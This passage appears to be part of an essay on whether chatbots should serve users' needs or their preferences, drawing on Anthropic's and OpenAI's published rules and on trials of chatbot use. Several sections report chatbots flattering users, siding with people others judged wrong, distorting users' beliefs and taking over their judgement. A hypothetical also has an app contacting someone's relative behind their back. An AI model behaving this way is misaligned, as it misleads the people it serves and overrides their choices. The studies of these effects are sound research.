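Two of the largest AI companies publish rules for how their chatbots should behave, and both sets of rules mix several of these targets. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's rules for its model Claude, says Claude should address "the needs of those it is helping". It uses "needs" loosely, to cover a person's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. For example, if a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is unwise, Claude should voice its concerns and then respect the programmer's decision.

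Wellbeing here includes a user's long-term flourishing. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to encourage a person to rely on it when this isn't in the person's interest. They accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", a standard close to Gabriel's informed preferences. In a case very like Walter's, where someone relies on Claude for emotional support, they say Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of it. They also warn against moralising and against imposing Claude's own idea of what is good for people.

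OpenAI puts more emphasis on what users intend. It reorganised its rules around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, while agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care means attending to the circumstances of those affected.

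The new rules also cover how a model should use past conversations as evidence of what someone wants. If Walter said last week that he missed his daughter, the chatbot could treat ringing her as one of his own aims, without relying on a theory of what old men need. If he has never said anything like that, Anthropic's rules seem to give a clearer reason to mention spending time with other people, though OpenAI could probably justify it as care. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI had already worked with more than 170 mental health experts to make ChatGPT better at guiding distressed people towards real-world support.

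Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. Askell and colleagues say Claude may not always live up to theirs, and OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its Model Spec, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Walter's case is difficult because nothing he asks for is dangerous on any particular night.

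### For and against a target of needs

Needs would give companies a minimum standard that they could defend almost anywhere. People who disagree about whether Walter should live with his daughter can agree that he should eat, sleep and not be utterly alone. Needs also provide a check on harmful requests. If a girl who is already dangerously thin asks for a diet of 500 kilocalories a day, her instructions, intentions and behaviour all favour providing it, but her need for food gives the chatbot a reason to refuse.

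However, most requests have nothing to do with needs in this sense. People ask for a poem, a summary or a spreadsheet formula, and to help them the chatbot has to know what they want. Even when a request does involve a need, many satisfiers may meet it. Walter could find company in a choir, a church or a card game, or by ringing his brother, and to choose which to suggest, the chatbot has to know his tastes and values as well as his need for company.

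Paternalism is also more worrying when one system advises millions of people. An interfering neighbour affects only a few people, but a chatbot with a mistaken idea of healthy friendship would repeat the mistake in every country where people use it.

It would also often have too little information about them. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people who talk to a chatbot every night are badly isolated. A system that correctly flagged 80% of them, but also wrongly flagged 20% of the others, would urge 160 isolated people to find company, along with 160 who already had plenty. Walter's nurse can see the photographs on his wall and the second cup in the sink, but a chatbot has only what he types, unless someone gives it access to much more of his life, which would be a serious intrusion.

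### A floor of needs, with choice above it

These arguments suggest a mixed design, in which needs set a floor and people's own values decide everything above it. Gabriel comes close to this in saying that AI should not act against human interests, and that principles can combine such limits with direction from the individual. Kazeev and Phan propose the same structure with a different floor.

The design works well for many requests. The chatbot writes whatever poem Walter wants, because no need is at stake. It refuses to help a man hide his neighbour's insulin, because the neighbour's need outweighs the man's wish. It can also avoid the trouble with lexical priority if its designers let it ignore tiny risks, as Ruth does when she goes on her pilgrimage.

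But "floor" could mean a limit on what the system itself does, so that it never helps to leave anyone without what they need, or a goal, so that it tries to make sure everyone has it. If the floor is only a limit, the chatbot may refuse to write a letter telling all of Walter's friends to stay away, but it may also talk to him every night for years without mentioning them. If it is a goal, the chatbot might contact his daughter behind his back. A sensible compromise is for the chatbot to tell Walter honestly what it has noticed, offer to help him find company, and drop the subject if he isn't interested.

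That compromise seems right for Walter, partly because his need and his values don't really conflict. Ruth's do. Suppose an app on her phone reminds her to inject insulin and messages her brother if she misses a dose. Before the fast, she tells it to do neither until the fast is over. She is competent, has talked to her doctor and her teachers, and knows she could die.

If the floor is a goal, the app should refuse to switch off the reminder, and message her brother if she stops injecting. That would use her own phone against a decision she is entitled to make, though it isn't as bad as a doctor injecting her by force. If the floor is only a limit, we have to decide whether switching off the reminder is more like hiding her insulin or like a nurse leaving the room when a patient asks. Appealing to the importance of needs may not help either, since on Frankfurt's and Fardell's accounts the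 fast could also be one of her needs.

The app's designers could reduce the conflict by having the app call for help once Ruth was too ill to decide for herself, but she may have refused that in advance. To go further, they would have to decide whether a competent adult may refuse what she needs to stay alive, which is a value judgement. A doctor who knows Ruth can make that judgement for her alone, but the company has to choose a default for every diabetic who uses the app. It could let users choose the setting in advance, but that would already put their choices above meeting their basic needs.

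## Whether AI systems that please people also meet their needs

A company can find out within minutes whether people like its chatbot by counting thumbs-up ratings or seeing which of two answers they choose. Finding out whether it meets their needs takes much longer. If Walter gave every bedtime conversation a thumbs-up for a year, the company still wouldn't know whether he had anyone close to him.

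Researchers often use preferences as a proxy even for values. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with values, 82% of which did this. The paper's own questionnaire asks users whether a system seems to understand what matters to them and to act on it. It could detect the problem when an assistant acting for a professor refuses a student an extension that the professor would have granted. But it measures only what users perceive, so a chatbot could probably score highly by flattering them.

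### Flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily 11 AI models take a user's side, using 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Other readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

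The researchers then asked 800 Americans to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour about as often as leading commercial models do, and half got one that disapproved. On scales from 1 to 7, people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. They also rated their chatbot's answers about 9% higher, and their likelihood of using it again about 13% higher.

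Some of this gap may come from the disapproving chatbot making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot for comparison because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Also, being less willing to apologise is bad for someone only if they owe an apology or the relationship is worth mending. Two further experiments partly address this second problem. In them, 1,605 people imagined being in quarrels where forum readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and flattery had an even larger effect.

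In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. For three weeks, those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. At the end, people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which means that a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the flattering group roughly 56% of the time.

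The flattered group spent just as much time with other people and did not feel significantly less understood by them. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot, and this seems to have made their friends look less impressive. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot, unlabeled, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

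Whether flattery left people's needs less well met depends on what they need. Self-determination theory holds that people need to feel close to others, and by that standard the flattered group may have had slightly less of what they needed. But if the need is for friends who will turn up when they are ill, three weeks of flattery made no visible difference.

### Company

Most of the evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes from the minutes after a conversation. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a chatbot every day for a week and felt less lonely after each session. On four of the seven days they were also significantly less lonely than a control group. But the control group also became less lonely over the week, perhaps because they found the daily check-ins caring.

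*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to nine groups. The groups differed in whether people typed, talked to a neutral voice or talked to an engaging voice, and in whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

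On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so there was no group without one to compare them with, and the time of year could explain both changes. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, after accounting for their starting levels. This is the trial's best-known result, but the researchers did not control how long anyone talked. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week would probably have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without either change causing the other.

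The randomized part of the trial is more favorable to chatbots. People spent the most time with the engaging voice, about six minutes a day compared with four for text. But among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. The difference in loneliness was only about 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, but it suggests that a more appealing chatbot isn't always worse for people.

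In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested both how appealing an AI was and whether it benefited users. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and showed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

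| Outcome | Difference made by warmth |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found it (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable (0–100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful (0–100) | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI company in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | No clear difference |

A month of warmth probably had almost no effect on the average person's emotional health, since the margin of error runs only from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. It could still have helped some people and harmed others, and few of the participants can have been as isolated as Walter.

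Early ratings were misleading even as a measure of what people like. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Companies that train chatbots on ratings of single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm one later. About 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from their chatbot while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. These people may come to need the chatbot even though it doesn't meet their need for company.

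Four weeks may be too short for the harms or the benefits to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about a year. It reports that sustained companionship with AI predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, though the researchers corrected for this statistically. Users also chose the service themselves, so people whose friendships were already failing may have turned to it for company.

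### Advice

Even advice that people follow may not make them feel better. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 British people. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice, but their wellbeing did not improve.

People who say they changed their behaviour after getting advice may have changed it less than they say. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when their choices carried real incentives.

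A wellbeing questionnaire can also miss a need that a chatbot has met. If a chatbot reminds Ruth to inject her insulin, she may be no happier at the end of the month than at the beginning, but without the reminder she might have been in hospital. Questionnaires are better suited to needs like company, where much of what matters is how people feel.

Companies hope to serve people's needs better by tailoring answers to each user. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Each chatbot had a summary of the user's earlier conversations, a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, or neither. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on tailoring. In the British trial of warm and cold chatbots, people thought the warm ones were better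 tailored to them even when the chatbots remembered nothing. So Walter's feeling that his chatbot knows him is poor evidence that it knows what he needs.

Most of these trials took place in Britain or the United States, and most relied on what people said about themselves. Many also used models that companies have since replaced. Nobody can tell from these samples whether a flattering chatbot would do less harm where people have a large family to contradict it, or more where relatives expect an apology after every quarrel.

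### Approval and regret

Anthropic has looked for a similar problem in ordinary use of its chatbot, Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to grade 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might weaken users' own judgement by distorting their beliefs about the world, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions that ought to reflect their values. For example, some users asked for the exact wording of message after message to someone they were dating, and seem to have sent what Claude wrote.

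Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use. This difference would fit the idea that pleasing people fails to help them mainly in personal matters. Someone who is told that her boyfriend is a narcissist may never find out whether he is, because that is much harder to check than whether code runs.

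The researchers also graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users had apparently acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but above average when they had apparently come to believe something false. People seem to mark a conversation down only once they have noticed the harm. Someone who has just become wrongly convinced that his neighbours are spying on him, for example, is likely to be grateful for the conversation.

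Training an AI system on people's preferences doesn't necessarily make it more likely to weaken their judgement. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, and generated 32 answers to each. They then picked the answers that scored highest with a program trained to predict which answers people would find helpful, honest and harmless. This did little to change the share of answers that weakened the user's judgement.

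The grading is fairly rough. The researchers report that the AI grader came within one level of human graders more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A grader that always answered "mild" would come within one level in every case except the severe ones.

The criteria also reflect a view about how people should live, because Sharma and colleagues think each person must discover their own values. They accept that deferring to others can be harmless, but on their scale anyone who regularly uses Claude to make value judgements gets a moderate rating. If Ruth asked Claude every day what her faith permits during the fast, she would probably get that rating. She might reply that her values require her to ask an authority, though she would have to explain why the authority should be a chatbot.

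### Scoring answers for flourishing

Trials are slow and expensive, so some developers score a chatbot's answers instead. Laukkonen and colleagues observe that most such tests look for failures. One of them, HarmBench, covers 510 kinds of harmful behaviour.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, released in 2025, is meant to measure something more positive. It comes from Gloo, an American technology company that serves churches and other religious organisations. Its 1,229 questions cover seven areas: character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health, material stability and faith. The first six match those in the Global Flourishing Study, and Gloo added faith. Some questions have a right answer, and AI models grade the replies to the rest against written criteria. When Gloo tested 28 models, the best scored 72 out of 100. The models tended to do worst on faith, character and meaning.

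The overall score is a geometric mean, which for seven areas is the seventh root of the seven scores multiplied together. This stops high scores in some areas from making up for a very low score in another. A chatbot that scores 80 in six areas and 10 in faith would get 70 with an ordinary average, but its geometric mean is about 59. If Gloo had left faith out, the same chatbot would score 80.

Gloo's decision to include faith could lower a chatbot's score by about 20 points. Faith isn't on the lists of needs by Doyal and Gough, Braybrooke, Max-Neef or Nussbaum, although many people would say they need it more than anything on those lists. A different company might have replaced faith with contact with nature, which is on Nussbaum's list, and ranked the models differently. Gloo has since produced a version of the test that judges answers by a Christian worldview, which at least makes clear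 whose values it applies.

Even an area of need that everyone accepts can be hard to score without relying on values. A test item in Biro's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Can Social Concepts Support Value Conflict Resolution in Language Models?*, describes a woman recovering from severe burnout. Her therapist says she needs a period of strict solitude, but her friends and family insist on gathering round her every day. The six possible responses range from spending all her time with them and ignoring the therapist to telling them that their help is an intrusion.

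The item is about the value of belonging, so the first response counts as the one most in line with it. A grader scoring for health would probably rank that response near the bottom. Doctors could investigate whether solitude speeds recovery from burnout, and if it doesn't, belonging and health don't conflict here. If it does, someone still has to decide how many weeks without friends a faster recovery is worth. A single score for flourishing would include that decision, whether or not anyone had made it deliberately.

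Biro tested whether a language model predicts people's choices differently when it has a profile of their needs. Biro gave two small Google models 616 situations, with and without a profile rating how strongly each of Maslow's five needs drove the person. Most profiles made little difference. A strong need for esteem had the largest effect, moving the smaller model's average prediction by 0.56 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but it moved the larger model's by only 0.05. Biro did not compare the predictions with what real people chose, so the small effects could be a fault in the models or about right. The profiles also described motives, which are not needs in the philosophers' sense.

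Using AI models to grade tests of flourishing creates another problem. Developers usually train these models partly on people's preferences, so a grader may share the weakness it is supposed to detect. A model that sides with the writer in half of the quarrels where other readers blame him may also give high marks to another chatbot that does the same. Human graders can check a sample of the marks, but they too may prefer the flattering answer. Both kinds of grader also assess only the reply, so a chatbot could get full marks for encouraging Walter to join a choir whether or not he ever went.
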